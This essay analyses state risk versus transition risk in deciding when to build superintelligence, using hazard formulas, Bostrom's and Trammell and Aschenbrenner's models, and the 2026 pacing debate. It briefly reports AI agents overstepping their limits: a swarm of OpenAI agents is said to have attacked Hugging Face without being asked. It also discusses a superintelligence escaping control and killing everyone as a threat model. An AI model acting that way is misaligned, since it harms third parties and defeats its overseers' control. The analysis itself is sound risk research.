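# State risk and transition risk in deciding when to create superintelligence

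## The choice between building superintelligence and waiting

State risk and transition risk are two kinds of danger that bear on when, if ever, humanity should create superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. State risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. A world without superintelligence remains vulnerable to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid strikes, and the chance that one of them happens grows with each year. Transition risk comes from changing to a new condition. For example, the first superintelligence might escape its makers' control and kill everyone. Delay alone doesn't remove this danger, but a hundred years of preparation might reduce it a great deal. Waiting may therefore lower the transition risk, but it increases the state risk.

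### The terms of the problem

A system would be a superintelligence if it surpassed the best physicists at physics, the best diplomats at a peace conference, and the best people in almost any other field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

Tool AI is AI restricted to bounded tasks, without general autonomous pursuit of goals. For example, a biologist gives a program a sequence of amino acids, and the program predicts the protein's shape and then stops. A system that was told to cure a disease, then rented computers, hired laboratories and revised its own plans for months, would not be tool AI.

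An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Examples would be an asteroid that killed everyone, or a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people lived on under it. A plague that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

Some advocates of delay want the extra time for a long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity deliberates about its long-term future before making irreversible choices. People might spend generations debating whether to settle other star systems or replace human bodies with digital minds, and do neither until the debate had matured. Such a period needs some measure of existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Without it, a catastrophe could kill everyone before the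 deliberation finished. A world that had dismantled its nuclear arsenals and could contain any new pathogen within days would be much closer to existential security than the present one.

### How a small yearly risk accumulates

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The background hazard, written λ, is the yearly hazard of existential catastrophe while superintelligence does not exist.

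It is tempting to add the years up, but at 1% a year that would make catastrophe certain after a century, which is wrong. Humanity faces the second year's danger only if it survived the first, so each year's risk applies to a slightly smaller chance of still being there. Let S(T) be the chance of surviving T years. Over a very short time this chance falls in proportion to itself, at the rate λS, and the only function that starts at 1 and behaves this way is S(T) = e^(−λT). The chance of catastrophe within T years is what remains:

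1 − e^(−λT)

| Background hazard λ | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% a year | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

These hazards are illustrative round numbers, not estimates. Total risk depends only on the product of hazard and time, so a tenfold cut in the hazard allows ten times as many years at the same total risk. When the product is small, adding up the yearly risks gives nearly the right total (for 0.1% a year over a century, the sum is 10% and the actual risk is 9.5%). The error grows with the product.

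If the hazard changes over time, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces λT in the formula. Any constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe practically certain in the end, because the sum grows without limit. But if the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the sum never exceeds about 0.144, and the chance of catastrophe over all future time is about 13%. So a civilisation that hopes to last needs the hazard to keep falling, even if it is already low this century.

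### What a century of waiting costs and buys

A century of deliberation may make the eventual transition safer, but the world must survive that century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. The untreated disease is unlikely to kill him on any given day, but the risk accumulates. Surgery might kill him immediately or give him years of healthy life. He may do well to wait for a better surgeon, though not indefinitely. Bostrom proposes this comparison in place of the more popular one, Russian roulette, in which the player could stay healthy by putting the gun down.

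The analogy assumes that a successful operation would cure the patient. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that shared human aims would reduce the other dangers humanity faces, for example by helping to avert wars and counter new bioweapons. If a successful launch did not reduce those dangers, humanity would face them whether or not it waited, so delay would add no state risk.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice depends on λ, the annual background hazard. Suppose that building superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, that a century of preparation would cut this to 5%, and that success would end the background hazard. If λ is 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving the century and then a 95% chance of surviving the transition, or about 86% overall. Waiting therefore carries a total risk of about 14%, which is lower than the 20%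 risk of building now. If λ is 1% a year and the AI risks are unchanged, waiting carries a total risk of about 65%.

Waiting to prepare also has limited benefit, because background risk accumulates in the meantime. A background hazard of 0.1% a year amounts to a 9.5% risk over a century. If today's transition risk were below 9.5%, waiting a century would raise the total risk even if it made the transition perfectly safe.

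### A ban, a tool-only period or a pause

People who want to hold back superintelligence disagree about how long to wait, which is T in the formula. A permanent ban, taken literally, would remove the transition risk but leave humanity with the background hazard forever.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have drafted a treaty that would ban superintelligence indefinitely. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's companion website, would commit member states not to develop superintelligence "by any means" and not to permit work that materially advances towards it. It defines superintelligence more narrowly than usual, as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *Article XV* gives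 the treaty "unlimited duration". A state could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making them. Even after leaving, it would remain subject to enforcement if credible evidence showed that it was working towards superintelligence, so withdrawal would not give it a lawful way to build one.

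Yet Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to want to prevent superintelligence for ever. Their preamble refers to preventing it "under present conditions". Bostrom observes that they appear to favour building it after a presumably very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, was more direct in a 2024 report. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile essay, quotes the report as saying that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", and that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". The treaty's "unlimited duration" means that it has no expiry date. The annotations to Article XV give examples of open-ended treaties that ended, including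 the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the United States left in 2019.

A tool-only period is one in which people may use tool AI but put off building superintelligence until later. MIRI's proposal is close to this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances until AI development "can proceed without these risks", while people kept the safe AI applications they already had. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the limits in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps used to train a model. The agreement would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations. It would prohibit further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations, and any training above 10²⁴.

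A cap on computation would match tool AI only imperfectly, because it does not measure autonomy. It could rule out a very large model that only predicts protein structures and still allow a smaller one that pursues goals on its own. A stricter tool-only rule would also have to restrict existing systems, since AI companies already run some that act for long stretches without instruction.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has gathered more than 30,000 signatures for a similar demand. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, which criticizes the institute's statement, describes it as calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Like MIRI's agreement, this prohibition would end when a condition is met, not on a set date. That is sensible if the aim is a safe transition, but nobody can say beforehand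 how many years of background hazard the world would be accepting. If the science of AI safety stalled, the prohibition could last indefinitely.

Bostrom proposes developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before using it at full scale, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is the best course for many of the parameter settings he tries. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system, and its returns to diminish after that. His calculation counts only the interests of people already alive, many of whom would die during a long delay, which favors a short pause. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

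### The dispute over pacing in 2026

The AI industry began openly disputing the timing of superintelligence in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but did not propose a halt. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He argued that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend), they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought the pause some people had proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak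 to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. On this view, the value of waiting a year depends on which systems exist to study during that year. Bostrom's case for pausing late rests on the same idea.

The newsletter writer Alberto says in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other heads of AI companies backed Amodei. President Trump rejected a slowdown.

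On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He proposed instead a legally required waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a markedly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself would try 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

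Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group's model suggests that a 60-to-90-day rule, in force from January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

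This disagreement is partly about whether rivals would also wait and partly about whether waiting is a good idea even if they did. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz tried to separate the two questions by asking Amodei to state whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. If so, his real objection is that someone would break the pause; if not, he must think that waiting does more harm than good even when everyone complies.

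The background hazard can hardly be a decisive reason against the delays that Amodei has in mind. A five-month delay adds about 0.04 percentage points to the chance of existential catastrophe at a hazard of 0.1% a year, and about 0.4 points at 1% a year. Even two years add only 2 points at the higher rate, so a delay of that length would be worth having if it did "greatly reduce" a substantial transition risk. Twenty years would add about 2 points at the lower rate and 18 at the higher, so for delays as long as Lifland's "many years", the decision starts to depend on the size of λ.

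## How state risk differs from transition risk

Bostrom distinguished the two risks in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing whether humanity should want technology to advance faster or slower.

### Bostrom's definitions

Bostrom defines a state risk as one whose total amount is "a direct function of how long the system remains in that state". A soldier who pokes his head above a parapet runs a state risk, because the longer he keeps it there, the more likely a sniper is to hit him. Most natural dangers to humanity are state risks, and so is the danger of a great war while no authority has power over the world's governments.

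Bostrom contrasts state risk with step risk, "a discrete risk associated with some necessary or desirable transition". Step risk vanishes once the transition is complete, and it usually doesn't depend in a simple way on how long the transition takes. Someone crossing a minefield doesn't halve the risk by running twice as fast, because the number of mines on the route stays the same.

He applied this to a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The danger might be about the same whether the rise took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours, and would depend mostly on the preparations people had made. He did not claim this about a rise lasting decades.

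Completing the transition ends its risk, but the new condition may have dangers of its own. The residual hazard, written μ, is the yearly hazard that remains after people have successfully created superintelligence. If μ is close to zero, success brings lasting safety, but if it is large, humanity has exchanged one state risk for another.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called step risk "transition risk" in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020). The idea is slightly older than Bostrom's book. According to *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for effective altruists), Nick Beckstead mentioned it in a 2013 talk or essay, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*.

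### What each risk implies about speed

Bostrom imagined a lever that changes the pace of history. Pulling it makes inventions and large political changes arrive sooner, while people go on being born, working and dying at the usual rate. If the lever sped up everything, including asteroids, it would change only the units in which people measure time. He asked how the lever should be set under the impersonal view, which counts people who may exist in the future as well as people who already exist.

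State risk is a reason to go faster. If each decade in the present condition brings some chance of nuclear war, spending fewer decades in it is safer, but only if humanity has a realistic chance of reaching a later period with much lower risks. Moving sooner into another condition that is just as dangerous and lasts forever would not save anyone in the end.

Transition risk by itself gives no reason to hurry or to delay. The risk depends on how well prepared people are when the transition happens, so the best pace is the one that prepares them best. Bostrom considered one exception, in which people know that a coming step would destroy humanity. They should then slow down or even reverse course, so that more generations could live first. He thought nobody had grounds for such certainty.

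He judged that the state risk of 2014 was low compared with the transition risks ahead. If technology froze at its present level, he wrote, an existential catastrophe within a decade or so would be very unlikely, while ten more years of preparation might considerably reduce the danger of later transitions. He concluded that the speed of technological development matters mainly because it affects how prepared humanity is. He noted that this judgement about delay applied to a time of low state risk. A freeze that began just after someone invented a cheap way to make lethal plagues would keep humanity in a much worse condition.

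*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the book, reports disagreement from Kenzi Amodei, who raised the Great Filter. The Great Filter is whatever obstacle explains why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations spreading through space. If it lies ahead of humanity, a runaway superintelligence is a poor candidate, since the machine might itself spread visibly through space. The lack of visible civilisations would then be some evidence that they tend to perish in other ways before building a superintelligence, which would make the state risk higher than it looks. But the obstacle may equally lie in the past. If life almost never begins, that alone would explain why we see no other civilisations, so the argument can raise an estimate of state risk without showing that it is large.

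The other half of Bostrom's judgement, that more time means better preparation, depends on the kind of preparation. His example was a new weapon that would give any later war a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Governments might need decades of experience to learn to avoid war, and cleverer scientists could do little to speed up that learning. He thought the control problem, making a superintelligence do what its makers want, was different. Nobody can gain direct experience of it before a superintelligence exists, so it calls for foresight and theory. Preparation then depends on how much intellectual progress people make, rather than on how many years pass.

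Dario Amodei's argument against a pause in 2023 doesn't fit this account well, because he treats safety research as partly experimental. If he is right, ten years of research with stronger models to study might achieve more than thirty years without them.

### Asteroids, arsenals and experiments

A danger is a state risk if it would continue even when nothing changed, and a transition risk if it would end as soon as people stopped changing things. Many real dangers partly meet both definitions.

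Asteroid impacts are a clear example of a state risk. The cumulative chance of a collision grows the longer humanity remains without a way to deflect asteroids. Leaving that state requires new technology, and a rocket that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Ending a state risk can therefore involve a transition risk, as is the case with superintelligence.

Nuclear weapons have posed both kinds of risk. Before the first test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was a transition risk, and it was over within moments of the test. The arsenals that followed are a state risk. They have threatened the world every year since, and would continue to do so even if all weapons research stopped.

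Some human-made risks are state risks. Nuclear arsenals are one example, and a stock of engineered viruses or a permanent surveillance state with unstable rulers would be others. This weakens an inference in the EA Forum's entry, which concludes that most existential risk probably comes from transitions because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be transition risks, and human-made risks are a much larger group. We can't tell from the larger share of human-made risk how much of the danger would remain if technological change stopped.

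*Existential Risk and Growth*, a set of conference slides by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), uses a frontier virology lab as an example of transition risk. Such a lab might alter a virus to see whether it spreads more easily. The experiment creates something new with unknown properties, and the danger would not arise if nobody ran such experiments. But if the lab then keeps the virus in a freezer or publishes the method, it also creates a state risk, because a leak or an attack could happen in any year.

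The classification also depends on which decision someone is making. Suppose laboratories run ten such experiments a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Each experiment is a small transition, but together they add about 0.01% a year to the risk. Someone choosing a date for superintelligence would count that as part of λ, the background hazard, along with the risk from asteroids. The distinction matters again if governments can stop the experiments, because a ban would reduce that part of λ to zero but would not change the risk from asteroids or existing warheads.

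Halting technological progress would remove the hazard from current research but leave the hazard from existing weapons. To predict how much a halt would reduce today's hazard, we therefore need to know how much of it comes from each, as well as its total size.

### When a transition contains state risk

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that people too often assert, without much defence, that the present is a brief "time of perils" after which humanity will be safe. Nuclear weapons seem to support his doubts, because their invention was a transition that left behind a lasting danger, which has risen and fallen with politics. A sceptic can ask why the risk should drop after the transition to AI when technology has so far mostly added to it.

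The best reply is to accept that nuclear risk is a state risk and ask whether any attainable arrangement of society would bring existential risk very low. If none would, humanity can't expect a very long future whatever it does. If one would, what matters is whether humanity reaches it before a catastrophe, and the dangers along the way can count as one large transition risk.

Suppose a crew must raise a sail to reach harbour. Someone might fall overboard while hauling on the ropes, which is a risk of the task itself. The crew must also stand on an exposed deck, where a freak wave could wash someone overboard, and the chance of that grows with every minute spent there. The danger from waves is a state risk within the transition. If the crew works slowly to avoid mistakes, it is exposed to that danger for longer.

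This doesn't prove that humanity can reach a state of negligible risk. We might settle into an arrangement whose risk is low but not negligible, say 1% a century, and Thorstad's doubts would then be right about the very long run. The argument also doesn't depend on the transition being sudden. If the hazard fell gradually over several centuries, the chance of surviving could be the same, and "a transition" would be little more than a convenient label.

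Describing a transition risk as a risk per century is convenient when nobody knows when the transition will happen. Suppose that raising the sail carries a 50% risk, that everything else is safe, and that the crew might raise it in any century but didn't in the last one. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives a one-in-three chance that they raise it in the next century, and so a risk of about 17%. The risk falling in the hundredth century from now is only about 0.01%, mainly because the crew will probably have raised the sail long before. A single transition at an unknown date therefore looks like an ongoing hazard that starts high and fades, so you can't tell from an estimate of risk per century alone whether it measures a state risk or a transition risk.

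### An arms race and a gradual rise

An arms race before superintelligence creates a state risk, even though the race exists only because a transition lies ahead. Suppose that the United States and China are each about a year from building a superintelligence, and each fears that the other will finish first. Either might attack the other's data centres, and the conflict might grow into a nuclear war. The chance of such a war grows with each month of the standoff, which makes it a state risk. It counts towards λ because superintelligence does not exist yet.

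This means that λ may rise as AI improves, and that the effect of a pause depends on what happens to the race. A pause that both sides trusted would lower λ, but one that left them a few weeks from superintelligence, each suspecting the other of cheating, could prolong the most dangerous part of the wait. The race also raises the transition risk, because a developer in a hurry may skip safety tests. Including the race in both risks is not double counting, because the war would happen before the launch and the loss of control would happen at launch.

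Bostrom's minefield analogy fits a rise to superintelligence that takes hours better than one that takes decades. Over decades, people would be using AI systems that were already dangerous while companies kept building stronger ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a similar but shorter period, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts eighteen months.

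Gan divides the danger into state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month the world stays at that level. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability developers add, regardless of how quickly they add it. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. During a complete pause, developers add no step hazard, but the systems already in use still add state hazard.

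Suppose, for example, that the gains in capability add a total of 0.10 to the cumulative hazard, and that the AI systems in use add 0.005 a year. If the rise in capability takes ten years, the cumulative hazard is 0.15, which gives a 14% chance of catastrophe. If it takes thirty years, the cumulative hazard is 0.25 and the chance is 22%. The slower rise is still better if people use the extra twenty years to make the systems or the advances much safer. In Gan's model, safety research does this by building up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous.

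The transition may also have no end point. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on economic growth and extinction, includes a case called "mounting extinction risk". In a world run by transformative AI, the yearly chance of extinction is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it climbs steadily as consumption grows exponentially. In another version, the yearly chance levels off at a ceiling. In both, the danger comes from the state the world has reached and lasts as long as that state does. It would belong to μ, and careful preparation for a single launch day would not remove it.

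### Several transitions in a row

Bostrom argued that it matters whether superintelligence arrives before or after other dangerous technologies that may be developed, such as advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule. A superintelligence could help people handle nanotechnology safely, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence any safer. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks in turn.

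Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk and superintelligence 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has a 72% chance of surviving both. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 80%. This is an argument for hurrying to build superintelligence, even though it is the riskier technology. As Bostrom pointed out, the argument assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If waiting until after nanotechnology would cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the chance of surviving both would be 81%, slightly higher than the 80% from hurrying, and the argument would fail.

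An indirect route to superintelligence can also add a transition. Some researchers would prefer to reach machine intelligence by whole brain emulation, copying a human brain in software, because they think emulations would be easier to control. Bostrom warned that even if this went well, humanity would still face a second transition, from emulations to artificial intelligence.

A long enough series of transitions resembles a state risk. If each of a hundred inventions has a 1% chance of destroying humanity, the chance that at least one does is 63%, however long the series takes. The economist Charles Jones has modelled technology as Russian roulette of this kind, and Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one. A civilisation that kept inventing forever at a constant risk per invention would certainly perish, but it could avoid further risk of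 this kind by stopping, whereas its risk from asteroids would continue.

### A mathematical version

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) expresses the distinction in two formulas. Let A be the level of technology, Ȧ its rate of increase in levels per year, and δ the hazard rate at a given moment. Before superintelligence exists, δ is the background hazard λ, except that it may now change with technology. Let X be the sum of δ over all future time, so that the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X).

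With pure state risk, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, δ = δ(A). To find the effect of speed, it helps to add up the danger level by level and not year by year. Passing through a small range of technology dA takes dA/Ȧ years, and so:

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

If technology advances twice as fast at every level, humanity spends half as long at each one and X halves. If the levels just ahead are more dangerous than the present one, people living through the acceleration might think it was making things worse, because the yearly hazard rises sooner even though the total falls.

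With transition risk, the hazard comes from the change itself:

δ = Ȧ^ζ f(A)

Here f(A) measures how dangerous the discoveries at level A are, and ζ (the Greek letter zeta) measures how the yearly danger responds to speed. If technology stops advancing, Ȧ is zero and so is the hazard. Adding up level by level, as before, gives:

X = ∫ Ȧ^(ζ−1) f(A) dA

When ζ = 1, the exponent is zero and Ȧ disappears from the formula. Doubling the speed doubles the danger in each year and halves the number of years, so the total danger stays the same. This case corresponds to Bostrom's minefield, with f(A) as the number of mines per metre.

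The table gives the chance of catastrophe while technology advances ten levels. The hazards are hypothetical, and all start at 1% a year when technology advances one level a year.

| Type of risk | One level a year | Two levels a year |
|---|---|---|
| State risk | 9.5% (10 years at 1%) | 4.9% (5 years at 1%) |
| Transition risk, ζ = 1 | 9.5% (10 years at 1%) | 9.5% (5 years at 2%) |
| Transition risk, ζ = 2 | 9.5% (10 years at 1%) | 18.1% (5 years at 4%) |

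A value of ζ above 1 means that experiments are more dangerous when run together than one after another. For instance, two new technologies might interact badly, or inspectors might be unable to watch both. Going slowly then lowers the total risk even if nobody uses the time to prepare. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total risk.

### Why standing still is not safe for ever

If technology stops at a level where the hazard is above zero, then under the formula for state risk δ stays constant, so X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

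At a constant hazard of 0.01% a year, catastrophe is eventually certain, but humanity would have an even chance of surviving about 6,900 years. The result is therefore not an argument against a pause of twenty years, or even two hundred. If advanced technology never becomes safe, catastrophe is certain with or without progress, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster growth can then shorten the time humanity has left. This agrees with Bostrom's advice to slow down before a step that is sure to be fatal.

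Under pure transition risk the conclusion reverses, because a world that stopped changing would be perfectly safe. The real world has both kinds. The simplest way to combine them is to let δ = s(A) + Ȧ f(A), where s(A) is the state hazard at each level and the danger of change has ζ = 1. Then:

X = ∫ [s(A)/Ȧ + f(A)] dA

Slowing down increases the first part and doesn't change the second. Stopping permanently before the dangerous levels avoids the part of f(A) that comes from them, but s(A) then accumulates without limit. In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage of the revised paper reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate stays above zero whenever there is any state risk, even if ζ is greater than 1.

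These results give weaker support for hurrying towards superintelligence than they may seem to, because they concern technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in their slides that the argument has no bearing on whether to slow certain sectors of AI development, and a tool-only period would be that kind of slowdown. People could keep improving vaccines, asteroid defences and safety research while holding off on one technology. If those improvements kept lowering the hazard fast enough, the proof of eventual catastrophe would not apply.

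The formulas also hold policy fixed, so society takes the same precautions at a given level of technology no matter how soon it reaches that level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that an optimal policy would usually strengthen the case for speed, because richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety and the prospect of a richer future makes survival worth more today. That argument depends on governments weighing safety against consumption well, and the dispute over AI in 2026 gives little reason to assume that they will.

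Precautions might instead improve with time alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is A multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)², which shrinks with the years t whatever happens to technology. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, X is 2 and the chance of surviving for ever is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the safety factor shrinks too slowly to offset the growth, so X is infinite and the chance is zero. Faster growth therefore makes catastrophe certain in this example, even though the risk is pure state risk.

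The same thing can happen to transition risk when ζ = 1. If safety research makes each dangerous step less dangerous over time, a society that takes the step later faces a smaller f at the same level of technology. The case for waiting to build superintelligence depends on this kind of progress continuing while superintelligence remains unbuilt. Theoretical work on the control problem might continue in this way, but research that requires ever stronger systems to study would eventually stop yielding new results.

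## How total risk depends on the date of creation

Suppose humanity will build superintelligence once, at a date it can choose, and safety research keeps making the launch less dangerous. Binder published a minimal model of this choice in 2021. According to Bostrom's summary of the model, the best date is when "the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard".

### The chance of success at each date

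The model has only two final outcomes. If the superintelligence does what its makers want, humanity is safe from then on. If it doesn't, or if another catastrophe strikes before the launch, humanity dies out. The only aim is to maximize the chance of the good outcome, so the model leaves out how people live in the meantime and any outcomes in between, such as a stable future full of suffering.

To reach the good outcome by launching at date t, humanity must first survive t years, which has a chance of e^(−λt), and then survive the transition, which has a chance of 1 − r(t). The chance of success is the product:

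P(t) = e^(−λt) (1 − r(t))

Waiting slightly longer changes both factors. The first shrinks at the proportional rate λ. The second grows at the proportional rate −r′(t)/(1 − r(t)), where r′(t) is the yearly change in transition risk, a negative number while the risk is falling. Waiting therefore helps as long as:

−r′(t)/(1 − r(t)) > λ

The "safety improvement" in Bostrom's summary is the left-hand side, the proportional growth in the chance of a successful launch, not the proportional fall in the risk. A one-point cut in the risk is therefore worth far more when the launch would probably fail. If a year's work would cut the risk from 20% to 19%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%, so it is worth waiting the year if λ is below about 1.2%. If a year's work would cut the risk from 90% to 89%, the chance of success rises from 10% to 11%, a proportional gain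 of 10%, which would justify waiting even with a background hazard of 9% a year.

The rule also applies to attempts that fail to produce superintelligence. If such a failure does little harm, humanity's situation is unchanged, and it faces the same choice between trying now and trying later.

### The launch threshold

To get a date out of the model, we need to say how r(t) falls. The simplest assumption is that waiting removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each year:

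r(t) = r0 e^(−αt)

Here r0 is the transition risk today and α is the safety progress rate. If α is 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to about 45% after one year and 18% after ten. The yearly fall in risk is αr, so waiting helps while αr/(1 − r) > λ. Rearranging gives:

r > λ/(λ + α)

The right-hand side is the launch threshold. While the transition risk is above it, waiting lowers total risk, and once the risk is below it, further waiting raises total risk. If r0 is already below the threshold, the best date is today. Otherwise, the best wait is the time r(t) takes to fall to the threshold:

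t* = (1/α) ln[r0 (λ + α)/λ]

The table applies these formulas to a launch that would carry a 50% risk today. The inputs are assumed, so the figures are not estimates of the real risks.

| Safety progress α | Background hazard λ | Launch threshold | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.1% a year | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 10% a year | 1% a year | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
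| 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 9% | 170 years | 77% |
| 1% a year | 1% a year | 50% | none | 50% |

In the first case, the total risk is just under 5%, with nearly 4 percentage points coming from the 39 years of waiting and only 1 from the launch. So even when humanity picks the best date, the wait can be more dangerous than the launch.

The cases with 17 and 170 years of waiting have the same threshold and the same chance of success because λ is a tenth of α in both. Slowing both rates tenfold only makes the wait ten times longer. We therefore need only the ratio of λ to α to decide how much transition risk to accept, but we need the rates themselves to choose a date. When λ is much smaller than α, the threshold is roughly λ/α.

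Dividing the background hazard, λ, by some factor therefore raises the chance of success as much as multiplying the rate of safety progress, α, by the same factor. If the chance starts at 77%, either cutting λ to a tenth or making α ten times larger would raise it to 95%, but the world with the larger α would create superintelligence sooner.

With λ at 0.1% and r0 at 50%, the best wait gets longer as safety progress slows, but only up to a point. It is 39 years if α is 10% and 231 years if α is 0.3%, though waiting 231 years raises the chance of success only from 50% to 60%. If α is only 0.1%, a year of research reduces risk too little to make up for a year of exposure, and the best date is today. Bostrom found the same pattern in his model, where the longest delays come with fairly slow safety progress and early launches are best when progress is very fast or very slow.

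### What a mistaken date costs

Nobody knows λ or α precisely, so it matters how much is lost by choosing the wrong date. The next table again assumes that r0 is 50% and α is 10% a year.

| Years of waiting | Success if λ = 0.1% | Success if λ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 81% | 74% |
| 20 | 91% | 76% |
| 40 | 95% | 66% |
| 60 | 94% | 55% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |

With the lower hazard (λ = 0.1%), the best wait is about 40 years, and launching 20 years too early reduces the chance of success more than launching 20 years too late. With the higher hazard (λ = 1%), a long delay reduces that chance much more. Someone who waited 39 years believing λ was 0.1%, when it was really 1%, would have a 67% chance of success, compared with 77% at the best date. Someone who made the opposite mistake, launching after 17 years when λ was 0.1%, would have an 89% chance instead of 95%.

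Two people whose estimates of λ differ by a factor of ten would still both wait until the transition risk had fallen to 9%, which takes 17 years. Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first decade. It is harder to postpone settling a disagreement about α, because if α and λ were both 1%, there would be no reason to wait at all.

### Other paths of safety progress

The launch threshold comes from assuming that the risk falls exponentially, so that each year's research removes less risk than the year before. Suppose instead that the risk falls by one percentage point a year, from 50% to zero. Each year then raises the chance of a successful launch by at least 1%. If λ is 0.1%, humanity should wait the full fifty years, which gives it a 95% chance of success, rather than accept even a small risk to launch earlier. But this assumes that the last percentage point of risk is as easy to remove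 as the first, which I find hard to believe of any engineering problem.

Progress might also stall and then resume. Suppose the risk stays at 20% for ten years, and then a breakthrough cuts it to 2%. During the stall, waiting one more year doesn't by itself lower the risk, so the year-by-year rule favours launching at once, with an 80% chance of success. Waiting for the breakthrough would raise that chance to 97% if λ is 0.1%. The rule gives the best date only when the proportional gains from waiting shrink steadily. When they don't, we have to compare P(t) at every date, and a few years without progress in safety research are not in themselves a reason to launch.

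### Why never launching does worst in the model

A constant λ makes catastrophe certain eventually, so never launching has no chance of success. In this model, any launch that might work is therefore better than never launching, even one with a 99% risk. This holds even if the danger is almost as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

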